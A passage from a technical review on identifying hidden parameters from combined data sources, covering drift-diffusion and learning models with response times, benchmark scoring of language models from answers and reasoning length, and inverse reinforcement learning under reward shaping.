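The drift-diffusion model describes a single decision between two options. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the favoured option at an average rate v, with random noise added at every moment. The person responds when the evidence reaches a threshold at +a, for the favoured option, or at −a, for the other. A large v means that the decision is easy, and a large a means that the person is cautious. If the noise has variance 1 per unit of time, two formulas link these parameters to the data:

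probability of the favoured choice = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

The choices depend only on the product of a and v. A hasty person with an easy decision (a = 1, v = 1) and a cautious person with a hard one (a = 2, v = 0.5) both make the favoured choice 88 per cent of the time, but their mean decision times are 0.76 and 3.05 seconds.

Accuracy and mean time together determine both parameters. If we score the favoured choice as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). This is 0.76 for both people, so av is 1 for both. Dividing the average choice by the mean time gives v/a, which is 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second. Dividing av by v/a gives a², so the threshold a is 1 for the first person and 2 for the second.

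The noise variance is set to 1 by convention. Doubling the drift, the threshold and the standard deviation of the noise changes neither the choices nor the response times, so the data determine drift and threshold only relative to the noise. A fitted difference in caution between two people could therefore come from a difference in how noisy their evidence is.

To combine the two models, researchers set the drift to b(Q_A − Q_B), where b is a scaling constant. The log-odds of choosing A are 2ab(Q_A − Q_B), so β equals 2ab. Pedersen and Frank (2020) point out in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models* that the softmax rule for two options is equivalent to a diffusion model that ignores response times. A low β in a choice-only fit may mean that the person is careless or that the values affect her only weakly.

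### Non-decision time

A recorded response time also includes the time a person takes to see the options and press a key. This non-decision time is a nuisance parameter that reintroduces the ambiguity. If the cautious person's non-decision time is 0.5 seconds, her mean response time is 3.55 seconds. The hasty person would have the same mean and accuracy with a non-decision time of 2.78 seconds. That is implausibly long, but smaller trade-offs are plausible. For example, a threshold of 1 with a non-decision time of 0.54 seconds gives the same accuracy and mean response time as a threshold of 1.2 with a non-decision time of 0.2 seconds.

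The spread of the response times can resolve this, because a constant delay shifts every response equally and leaves the spread unchanged. The hasty person's decision times have a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds, and the cautious person's have a standard deviation of 2.34 seconds.

The experimenter can also add decisions of a different difficulty. If the two options are equally good, v is 0 and the mean decision time is a², which is 1 second for the hasty person and 4 seconds for the cautious one. Compared with the easier decision, the hasty person slows down by 0.24 seconds and the cautious one by 0.95. Subtracting the mean response times cancels the non-decision time if its average is the same at both difficulties. This method still works if the non-decision time varies from trial to trial, whereas the first method needs a separate estimate of that variation because it adds to the spread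 of response times.

### What response times add about learning

The slow and fast learners illustrate where response times help. If both have the threshold a = 1, then b is 5 for the slow learner and 2.5 for the fast one.

| Wins so far | Chooses A, α = 0.1 | Chooses A, α = 0.2 | Mean decision time, α = 0.1 | Mean decision time, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.92 s | 0.92 s |
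| 3 | 94% | 92% | 0.65 s | 0.69 s |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.31 s | 0.44 s |
| 20 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 0.23 s | 0.40 s |

After ten wins both people choose A almost every time, so more choices add little information. Their decision times are still falling, and they fall more for the slow learner, whose values have not yet levelled off. Decision times don't help distinguish the two people early in learning, because both have the same drift after the first win. Response times therefore reduce the trade-off between the learning rate and the scaling constant but do not remove it.

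Ballard and McClure found that adding response times substantially improved the recovery of learning rates in both simulations and real data. Bayesian priors, which favour parameter values the researcher considers plausible beforehand, helped further in the simulations. In the real data, where the priors may have been wrong, they interfered with the benefit of the response times.

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, studied a parameter that is harder to estimate. In their task, each first choice usually leads to one pair of further options, but in 30 per cent of trials it leads to a second pair. A weight w measures how far people plan using this structure instead of repeating first choices that led to a reward. The researchers simulated people with known parameters, fitted the simulated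 data, and correlated the true values with the recovered ones. The table gives the correlations for w and for the first-stage learning rate.

| Trials | w, choices only | w, with response times | Learning rate, choices only | Learning rate, with response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The second choice makes response times informative about planning. People who plan tend to reach the better pair of options through the common transition. In the simulations, the values of the two options differed by 0.59 on average in that pair and by 0.27 in the other, and a larger difference gives a faster response. Planners therefore respond faster after common transitions than after rare ones.

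The improvement did not carry over to 554 real people aged 14 to 24, tested twice about a year and a half apart. Without response times, the correlation between a person's two estimates of w was 0.16 or 0.21, depending on the fitting method. With response times, it was 0.20 or 0.14. If the estimates from each session had correlated 0.9 with the true values, and w had stayed constant, the two estimates would have correlated about 0.8. Either the participants changed a great deal, which is possible at that age, or the model describes real people less well than simulated ones. A recovery test cannot distinguish these explanations, because it fits the model to data that the same model generated.

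Response times improved stability when Shahar and colleagues measured planning without the learning model. They computed one planning score from choices and another from response times, then estimated a common factor behind the two. The factor's correlation between sessions was 0.75, compared with at most 0.40 for either score alone.

### A learning rate in schizophrenia

Joint fitting can also change a clinical conclusion. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from a task in which people learn by trial and error which of three responses belongs to each of two to five images. Earlier studies using choice-only models had concluded that people with schizophrenia have impaired working memory but intact reinforcement learning.

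Working memory can store the right response after a single success, but it holds only a few items and loses them as other images appear. Reinforcement learning is slow but has no such limit. Both usually favour the same response, so a correct choice does not show which one produced it. Response times help tell them apart because reinforcement learning gradually makes people respond faster, most visibly in late trials with many images, when working memory is overloaded.

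The joint model was a race between three accumulators, one per response, whose speeds depended on both systems. The person gave the response whose accumulator first reached a common threshold, which could rise with the number of images. Bera and colleagues compared 87 healthy people with 67 people with schizophrenia and found a lower learning rate in the patients (0.0045 against 0.0073; 94 per cent interval for the difference, 0.0009 to 0.0046). Choice-only fits to the same people had found no group difference in the learning rate, though they had found one in how fast working memory decays, which the joint model confirmed.

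The patients also raised their thresholds less when there were more images. Choices provide little evidence of this, but the response times at the start of a block provide more. Participants saw all the images before the block started, so slower first responses in blocks with more images could not reflect anything they had learned. Bera and colleagues interpret the slowing as extra caution because participants expected a harder block. The cause of the patients' lower learning rate is less clear. It could be their treatment, since antipsychotic drugs block dopamine, which is involved in learning from reward.

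The learning rate is still somewhat hard to separate from the influence of the values on behaviour. At these rates, ten rewards close only about 7 per cent of the gap between an action's starting value and the reward in healthy people, and about 4 per cent in patients. The values grow almost linearly over that range, so halving the learning rate has nearly the same effect as halving the values' influence. The data show that slow learning affects the patients' responses less, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a lower learning rate or a weaker influence of the values is responsible.

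### When the response-time model is wrong

A joint fit uses one learning rate for both choices and response times, so an error in the response-time model can distort the estimate. In the earlier example, the learner with α = 0.2 responds after 0.44 seconds once she has won ten times. If practice with the keys had shortened her non-decision time by 0.13 seconds over those trials, her times would match those of the learner with α = 0.1. A model with a constant non-decision time would attribute the speed-up to learning and shift its estimate of α towards 0.1. Choice-only fits avoid this error because they ignore response times.

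Miletić and colleagues (2021), in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, showed that the concern applies to the most widely used joint model. They fitted this diffusion model to data from 55 people who each made 208 choices. It captured the rise in accuracy but severely overestimated the spread and skew of the response times. A race model, in which each option has its own accumulator, fit much better. On a measure where lower is better, it scored 4,577, compared with 7,673 for the diffusion model. Letting the non-decision time vary between trials removed most of the diffusion model's misfit and lowered its score to 4,844.

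The average learning rates were nevertheless similar, at 0.14 with the standard diffusion model and 0.13 with both the race model and the repaired diffusion model. The non-decision time changed far more, from 0.30 seconds in the standard diffusion model to 0.11 in the race model. In another experiment, where the better option switched partway through, the average learning rate was 0.40 from choices alone, 0.38 with the diffusion model and 0.35 with the race model. Misspecification here mostly distorted estimates of the parameters that only the response times inform. However, similar averages do not guarantee similar estimates for each person, which studies of individual differences depend on.

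Bera and colleagues' learning rate estimates depended on the model, with choice-only fits giving higher values than joint fits. When they simulated data from the joint model, choice-only fits overestimated the known learning rate, but this result assumes that the joint model is right. They then fitted each model to data simulated from that same model, and the joint model still recovered the learning rate better, despite having more parameters.

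Neither simulation can show that people behave like the joint model, so the most useful check came from choices that no model had been fitted to. After the learning blocks, participants saw pairs of images from different blocks and judged which had earned more reward. Working memory was of little use after so long, so these choices should depend on slow learning. In the healthy group, values from the choice-only model overpredicted accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points, while values from the joint model underpredicted it by 1.9. The choice-only predictions were also overconfident. But averaged over all test trials, the joint model's advantage in predicting individual choices was not statistically significant.

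The test supports the joint model's lower estimates, but Bera and colleagues note that the model misses an initial slowing of responses in blocks with many images. In *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times*, Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues (2024) derive choices and response times from a single process of sampling possible plans, rather than attaching a separate response-time model to a learning model.

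### Preferences from choices and response times

The same formulas can be used to measure how much people prefer one option to another when they choose between products, meals or sums of money. The drift is then the difference in utility between the options. Suppose a shopper with a threshold of 1 is shown two recommended products, and her drifts towards skipping them are 2 and 4. She skips the first 98.2 per cent of the time and the second 99.97 per cent, so a shop would need thousands of choices to see that she dislikes the second more. Her decision times show the difference more clearly, because she takes almost twice as long on average to decide about the first product (0.48 seconds) as about the second (0.25 seconds).

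*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) generalizes this comparison. If the threshold is known, a choice alone carries Fisher information a²(1 − tanh²(av)) about the drift, and a choice with its decision time carries information equal to the mean decision time. For the second product these values are 0.0013 and 0.25, so one choice with its time carries as much information as nearly 190 choices alone. When the two options are equally attractive, both values are a², so the time adds no information about the drift.

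The method proposed there estimates preferences from the ratio of the average choice to the mean decision time, which is v/a. If the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its features, an ordinary linear regression on these ratios estimates the weights. The unknown threshold rescales all the weights equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of options. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, a system that used response times identified the best option within a fixed time budget more reliably than one that used choices alone.

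The ratio uses only the decision time, so the method assumes that the non-decision time is known. If the shopper needs 0.5 seconds to see the product and press a key, and the analyst ignores this, the ratios for the two products are 0.98 and 1.33 instead of 2 and 4, and no preference, however strong, can give a ratio above 2. The ratios still rank the preferences correctly, but the differences between strong preferences shrink. In the simulations, not knowing the non-decision time had a negligible effect on performance, perhaps because the task was only to find the best option.

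Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use the same ratio but avoid most assumptions about how the times are distributed. For a choice z, scored +1 or −1, and a time t, they minimise the average of tg²/2 − zg, where g is the model's prediction for the ratio. The cautious person's average choice is 0.76 and her average time is 3.05, so the minimum is at g = 0.25, her true v/a. The estimate is correct whenever the model can express the true ratio, even if the response times have a different spread or skew from those of a diffusion model. However, a non-decision time included in t would still distort the ratio.

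Echenique and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Adding response times improved the predictions and raised the estimated discount factors, so people appeared more patient than their choices alone suggested. The researchers consider these estimates more credible because the model that produced them predicts better.

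That argument depends on the threshold staying the same from one question to the next. If people become more cautious when larger sums are at stake, as Bera and colleagues' participants did in harder blocks, they take longer to decide and v/a falls even though their preference has not changed. An analyst who assumes a constant threshold would mistake the caution for a weaker preference. The analyst could detect the error from choices, because a higher threshold makes them more consistent. But this works poorly for strong preferences, where people choose the same option almost every time and response times add the most information.

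## A language model's ability from its answers and the length of its reasoning

A benchmark for language models works like an exam. Every model answers the same questions, and testers try to infer each model's ability from which answers it gets right. They can also record the length of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its final answer) as a rough counterpart of a person's response time.

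### Item response theory

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, counts every question equally. Item response theory, a method for analysing exams, allows for differences between questions and assumes that each test taker has a hidden ability θ. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this method to score language models by ability instead of accuracy.

In one common version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability Φ(aθ + b), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here b measures how easy the question is, and the slope a measures how much ability matters. If two questions both have b = 0, a model of average ability (θ = 0) gets each right half the time. If their slopes are 1.33 and 0.58, a model with θ = 1 gets the first right 91 per cent of the time and the second 72 per cent.

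Equivalently, a model has a margin on each question, equal to aθ + b plus random noise of variance 1, and answers correctly when the margin is above zero. Doubling every ability θ and halving every slope a leaves every probability of a correct answer unchanged, so analysts fix the variance of ability at 1. A question's loading is then the correlation between ability and the margin, a/√(a² + 1), which is 0.8 for the first question and 0.5 for the second.

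The share of models that solve both questions determines the correlation between the two unobserved margins. That correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. About 32 per cent of models would solve both questions, compared with 25 per cent if the margins were unrelated. Loadings of 0.64 and 0.625 have the same product, so the answers to two questions do not determine each loading separately.

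### Two questions with recorded lengths

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second hidden trait, the model's general tendency to write long chains. The logarithm of a chain's length equals a typical value for the question, plus a length loading times this trait, plus random noise. Across models, the trait and ability are normally distributed with correlation ρ. (The paper uses the opposite trait, speed, so its ρ has the opposite sign.) The structure comes from psychologists' models of exam response times. *Position* (2025), which calls for AI evaluations based on a theory of capability, also lists those models as a candidate. Unlike the drift-diffusion model, the latency-response model does not derive answers and times from a single decision process.

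Suppose the two questions have length loadings of 0.6 and 0.3, ρ is 0.5, and the log lengths are scaled to have variance 1. The correlation between the two log lengths is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which again determines only the product of the two loadings. Each correlation between a margin and a log length equals ρ times an answer loading times a length loading.

| | Length, question 1 | Length, question 2 |
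|---|---|---|
| Answer, question 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Answer, question 2 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

In the column for question 1's length, ρ and the length loading are the same in both rows, so they cancel, and the ratio of the two answer loadings is 0.24/0.15 = 1.6. Their product is 0.40, so they are 0.8 and 0.5. In the top row, the ratio of the length loadings is 2, and their product is 0.18, so they are 0.6 and 0.3. Then ρ is 0.24/(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.5.

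The recovery is exact except for signs. Reversing the signs of all abilities, both answer loadings, and ρ together leaves all six correlations unchanged. Requiring that higher ability mean more correct answers removes this ambiguity, and a similar convention fixes the sign of the length trait.

If ρ is 0, the recovery fails, because all four entries in the table are 0 and the ratios are undefined. The answer loadings could then be either 0.8 and 0.5 or 0.64 and 0.625, and the length loadings could be either 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.2. Testing more models would not help. A small ρ causes a similar problem in practice. Even with ρ = 0.5, a correlation estimated from 138 models, the number in Xu and colleagues' main analysis, has a standard error of about 0.085, which is larger than the smallest entry in the table.

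In the two-weight network, the output and the hidden reading both depended on w, so measuring them separately was enough. Here the answers depend only on the answer loadings and the lengths only on the length loadings. If a laboratory recorded the answers of some models and the chain lengths of others, it would learn only the products 0.40 and 0.18. The table requires both records from the same models, just as the covariance between two variables requires measuring them together.

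### Three or more questions

With a third question, each channel's data are enough to determine its own loadings. If the third answer loading is 0.6, the pairwise products of the answer loadings are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, and 0.40 × 0.48/0.30 = 0.64, the square of the first loading. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* for models in which observed variables are linear combinations of hidden factors plus noise. They also note that when the factors are independent, each must affect at least three observed variables for all the loadings to be identifiable, which is why two questions are too few at ρ = 0.

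Xu and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable if at least three questions have nonzero answer loadings, at least three have nonzero length loadings, and the loadings of each kind have a positive sum. The theorem sets no condition on ρ. For an ordinary benchmark with dozens of questions, the answer loadings are therefore identifiable without the lengths, and any benefit from including the lengths is greater precision.

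Requiring only a positive sum allows some questions to have negative loadings, so stronger models do worse on them. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) instead requires every slope to be zero or positive, so greater ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Xu and colleagues found a few slopes near or below zero in all four of their benchmarks, and suggest that wrong answer keys or grading errors may be the cause.

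### Tests on open models

Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They used two prompts and treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate test taker. After they removed test takers with no correct answers, 138 remained.

They estimated the question parameters and ρ with a stochastic version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Each round draws plausible values of the two traits for every test taker, given the current estimates, and then updates the estimates to fit the draws. Later rounds count for less, so the estimates settle. They then held the question parameters fixed and computed the most probable ability and length trait for each test taker.

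Stronger models wrote longer reasoning on all four benchmarks, and the correlation between ability and length, ρ, was higher on harder ones. Length improves an ability estimate more when this correlation is stronger. Xu and colleagues show that the precision of the estimate (1 divided by its variance) is approximately 1/(1 − ρ²) plus the Fisher information from the answers. If ρ is 0.8, the first term is 2.8, compared with 1 when the analyst ignores length. If the answers contribute 5, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.41 to 0.36. If they contribute 50, it falls by less than 2 per cent.

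More length data cannot raise the first term above 1/(1 − ρ²). Knowing a model's length trait exactly would still leave a variance of 1 − ρ² in its ability before any answers are seen, or 0.36 when ρ = 0.8. Accordingly, in Xu and colleagues' simulations, the advantage of using length as well as answers shrank as the number of questions rose from 20 to 200 and as the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

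On the real data, they compared the joint model with item response theory on answers alone.

| Test | Measure | Answers only | Answers and lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict unseen answers | Mean absolute error | 0.269 | 0.183 |
| Estimate ability from five separate sets of 100 questions | Variance between sets, summed over test takers | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Estimate slopes from 50 test takers | Distance from estimates with all 140 | 28.8 | 3.9 |
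| Estimate slopes from 75 test takers | Same | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Estimate slopes from 100 test takers | Same | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The prediction test used the 100 questions of the three smaller benchmarks. The researchers estimated the question parameters from 100 test takers, then used 80 questions to estimate the abilities of the other 28 and predicted their answers to the remaining 20. The joint model had a lower mean absolute error in all five rounds, but this error can be lower when predictions are overconfident. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right, predicting 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.32, while predicting 1 gives 0.2. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more extreme predictions, which would not have this advantage under squared error.

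The lower variance across question sets shows that the estimates are more consistent, but not that they are more accurate. A ranking based only on how much each model usually writes would probably be consistent too.

The difference is large with 50 test takers because answers alone can give infinite estimates. If every test taker above some ability solves a question and every one below it fails, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Reasoning lengths add evidence about each test taker's ability, which made the estimates much more stable with 50 test takers, but the benefit had disappeared at 75.

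Including the lengths also changed the rankings. On AIME25, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered 15 questions correctly with chains averaging 5,168 tokens, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered 14 with chains averaging 5,922. The Thinking model ranked higher when ability was estimated from answers alone, but the Instruct model ranked higher under the joint model. Qwen3-32B also answered 14 correctly and averaged 8,333 tokens, yet it stayed below both, so length alone did not determine the order.

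### Wrong answers can take longer

The joint model assumes that a language model's answers and chain lengths are independent once its ability and length trait are known. Its answer to a question should then be unrelated to whether its chain on that question was unusually long. *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* reports that human exam data often violate this assumption.

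*Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2017) describes causes that link time and accuracy in opposite directions. A person who is unusually careful on one question takes longer and is more often right, while a person who finds a question unusually hard takes longer and is more often wrong. Since different causes can produce similar patterns, answers and times may not be enough to tell them apart. The paper suggests adding further channels, such as eye movements or people's own accounts of how they solved a problem.

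A tester can check the assumption for a language model by asking it the same question many times. The model's ability, its length trait and the question's parameters stay fixed, so if the assumption holds, right and wrong answers should have chains of similar length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On problems that a model got right only some of the time, its wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Both models are among those that Xu and colleagues tested.

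Other studies report similar patterns. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found that failed responses were longer than successful ones in the ten best models on a chemistry benchmark. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that very short reasoning chains can also be wrong because they leave out necessary steps, so accuracy rises and then falls with length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found broadly consistent patterns in three more models, though these were clearer for some models and difficulty levels than for others. A longer chain can thus indicate a likely mistake when we compare one model's attempts, even though it can indicate a stronger model when we compare different models.

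In the two-question example, independence makes the loadings identifiable. If each question can have a direct link between its answer and its length, different loadings can give the same six correlations as before. For example, answer loadings of 0.64 and 0.625, length loadings of 0.48 and 0.375, and ρ = 0.5 do so when the direct links add 0.086 to the correlation between answer and length for the first question and subtract 0.042 from it for the second. The four correlations between the two questions still determine ρ up to sign, since 0.12 × 0.15/(0.40 × 0.18) = 0.25, which is ρ².

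With three or more questions, direct links between answers and lengths no longer make the loadings ambiguous, because each channel determines its own loadings. The links can still bias a fit that ignores them. Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated answers and lengths that did not follow the distributions it assumes, and it still ranked abilities better than answers alone did. But those simulations kept answers and lengths independent given the traits, so they do not test for this bias. The researchers acknowledge that long but mistaken reasoning on hard questions may violate their assumption of one correlation for all models, and they propose modelling the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

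### Training, token limits and prompts

The correlation between ability and length is a property of the tested population, and a change in training methods could alter it. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning partly because long solutions contribute more tokens to each training update, even when they are less accurate. *ShorterBetter* instead trains models towards more efficient lengths. If such training shortens a model's reasoning but leaves its answers unchanged, the joint model will still give it a lower ability estimate. With ρ = 0.8 and answers that contribute a precision of 5, two models with identical answers but length traits one standard deviation apart would get ability estimates about 0.29 apart.

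Token limits affect both the answers and the measured length of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues stopped each response at 10,240 tokens. If a model needed 15,000, its recorded chain would be too short and its answer would probably be wrong. Qwen3-32B's average of 8,333 tokens on AIME25 suggests that many of its chains came close to the limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that responses near a limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but that longer responses were also wrong more often among those that finished well before the limit. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), accuracy on competition problems fell from 69.4 per cent without a limit to 41.9 per cent with a limit of 100 tokens, while the average response shrank from 220 words to 31.

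One of Xu and colleagues' two prompts told models to be "clear and concise". The other asked them to think step by step and included a worked example. A model could have a different length trait under each prompt. Treating a model under each prompt as a separate test taker allows for this, but it violates the assumption that test takers are independent. Related models also violate this assumption, and 20 of the tested models come from the developers of Qwen. Xu and colleagues suggest grouping models by family in a future version.

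Each model also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Xu and colleagues counted the tokens in each chain with the tokenizer of the model that wrote it. If one tokenizer produces 20 per cent more tokens from the same text, all of that model's log lengths rise by 0.18. Most of this increase would go into the model's estimated length trait and, because ρ is positive, its estimated ability would rise too. Like the unknown gain on the hidden reading, this factor needs a separate calibration, which is easy here because a tester can count every chain with the same tokenizer.

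## Reward functions inferred from behaviour

Psychologists who estimate a learning rate choose the rewards in their experiment, but outside the laboratory, researchers usually don't know what a person or an animal finds rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring these rewards from behaviour. Biologists use it to study animals' goals, and engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify.

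The usual model has a set of states and a set of actions, and each action leads from one state to the next with known probabilities. The reward function R assigns a number to each step. The agent values a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer can learn the policy by watching for long enough, so the policy is the observation channel here.

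Suppose a worker decides every morning whether to work at home or in the office. A day in the office has a reward of 1 and a day at home 0, and the state is where she worked the day before. She chooses by the softmax rule, as in the learning models, but the rule uses long-run values and a randomness λ = 1/β in place of the inverse temperature β. If λ is 1, she chooses the office with a probability of 73 per cent, wherever she worked the day before.

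### Reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged

Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice, because the worker receives it whatever she does. (This would not be true if she could resign, since a bonus for every working day would make resigning less attractive.)

Potential shaping is a larger family of changes that replaces R with R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the potential Φ assigns any number to each state. Let Φ be 0 for home and 10 for the office, and let γ be 0.9.

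| Day before | Today | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0 | 0 |
| Home | Office | 1 | 10 |
| Office | Office | 1 | 0 |
| Office | Home | 0 | −10 |

The original reward describes someone who likes being in the office, and the shaped reward describes someone who likes arriving there and hates going home, but both give the same behaviour. Under the shaped reward, a day in the office gives 10 and going home the next day gives −10, which is worth −9 today, so the visit is worth 1. In general, the term γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the discounted term −Φ(s) from the next. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which no choice affects.

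Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a known γ and λ, any assignment of long-run values to the states fits the observed policy, and each assignment corresponds to exactly one reward function. With n states, the policy therefore leaves n dimensions of the reward undetermined. The worker's reward function has four numbers, and her policy determines two, leaving the constant and the difference in potential between the office and home undetermined.

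If λ is unknown, her choices don't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and λ doesn't change how often she makes each choice. Response times don't determine the scale either, but a reward of known size would. If an offer of €20 for each day at home made her choose each place half the time, a day in the office would be worth €20 to her.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals less about its reward function. If the worker went to the office every day, any positive reward for the office would explain it. A reward of zero for everything would also explain it, because all actions would then be equally good, unless the observer assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of the equally good actions.

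The reward is also ambiguous if it depends on chance outcomes. Suppose the worker's team is in the office on a random half of the days. A reward of 1 for every office day has the same average as a reward of 2 when the team is there and 0 when it isn't, so both lead to the same choices.

### Comparing sources of data

People can reveal their rewards in ways other than acting, such as by comparing two sequences of events. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat each source of data as an observation map, which groups together reward functions that are observationally equivalent. One source is no more ambiguous than another if every pair of rewards that is equivalent under the first is also equivalent under the second.

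The table lists four sources from least to most ambiguous, assuming that the agent can reach every state and, for the first three, that the observer knows how random the agent's behaviour is.

| Source | Reward changes it misses |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any two stretches of behaviour | None, for steps that can occur |
| Noisy choices between complete sequences | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
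| Noisy policy | All shaping, and changes that keep the average over chance outcomes |
| Optimal actions only | All of the above, rescaling, and any other change that leaves the best actions the same |

Choices between stretches of behaviour reveal so much because one of the stretches can be empty. If the worker could choose between nothing and a single day in the office after a day at home, she would choose the office day 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and 99.995 per cent under the shaped one. Her choices are noisy, so how often she picks the better stretch shows how much larger its reward is. If she always picked it, her choices would show only the order of the rewards.

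Two sources are incomparable if each distinguishes some pair of rewards that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources, X and Y, leaves less ambiguity than either alone. The combination distinguishes every pair of rewards that X distinguishes. It also distinguishes some pair that X cannot, because Y does. The combination is therefore strictly less ambiguous than X, and the same argument applies to Y.

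The theorem does not determine how much ambiguity remains, but in one case there is none. Suppose one source gives the expected total reward of each action in each state, and another gives the total reward of each complete sequence of steps that can occur. The first is unaffected only by changes that preserve each action's average reward over chance outcomes, and the second only by shaping whose potential Φ is zero at every starting state. A change that affected neither would be shaping that averages zero for every action, so Φ(s) would equal γ times the average of Φ(s′). The largest absolute value of Φ would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere, because γ is less than 1. Together, the two sources therefore determine the reward of every step that can occur.

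Skalse and colleagues caution that such pairs are unusual, because most data sources have similar ambiguities if the environment stays the same. For example, suppose an observer of the worker's daily choices also asks her to compare complete sequences that all start after a day at home. Since the potential of home is 0, each sequence's total is the same under the original and shaped rewards, so the observer cannot use her comparisons to distinguish the two rewards either. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

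### Two discount factors

Suppose a second worker has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. Shaping built for 0.9 can be split into two parts:

R + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [R + 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.4Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is shaping for a discount factor of 0.5, so it doesn't affect her behaviour. The remaining term, 0.4Φ(s′), acts as an extra reward for arriving in state s′. This term is 4 for the office, so the log-odds of going there would be 5 instead of 1.

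| Reward | Chooses office, γ = 0.9 | Chooses office, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 73% |
| Shaped for 0.9 | 73% | 99.3% |

If the second worker goes to the office 73 per cent of the time, that rules out the shaped reward and every other potential that differs between home and the office. If Φ is constant, the residue is the same in every state and has no effect, so the constant shift remains undetermined, as does the scale if λ is unknown.

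The two discount factors must also differ enough for the difference to be detectable. With a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, the shaped reward would predict 75.0 per cent and the original reward 73.1. Separating these predictions by three standard errors would take about 4,800 observed days, compared with about 26 days for 0.5.

### When two experts determine the reward

Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts (the observed agents in inverse reinforcement learning) with the same reward function determines that function up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing". In such environments, any change to the reward other than a constant shift would alter the behaviour of at least one expert. This is the rule for joint fits, applied to two experts instead of two instruments.

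*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that a computer can check to determine whether behaviour in two environments identifies the reward. The test uses a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities of the two environments, with two columns per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix is one less than its number of columns.

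If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. For every non-constant potential, there must be some state in which the choice of action changes the expected potential of the next state. The worker's two actions lead to different places, so her case meets this condition. The same condition makes the reward identifiable from a single expert if the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the current state.

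Rolland and colleagues tested their theory on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. A single expert's behaviour left 100 of the 400 reward values undetermined. The behaviour of two experts with different discount factors determined the reward up to a constant, and so did that of two experts whose moves went wrong at different rates.

Whether observing behaviour under different transition probabilities helps to identify the reward depends on whether the reward attaches to the decision or to the outcome. Suppose a train strike sends the worker home on half of the days when she sets out for the office, and γ is 0.9. If the rewards attach to her decision, she sets out 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and 99.6 per cent under the shaped one. If they attach to where she ends up, she sets out 62 per cent of the time under both. In that second case, shaping leaves behaviour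 unchanged for any transition probabilities, so only a different discount factor can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume that the reward depends on the state and the action, not on the outcome.

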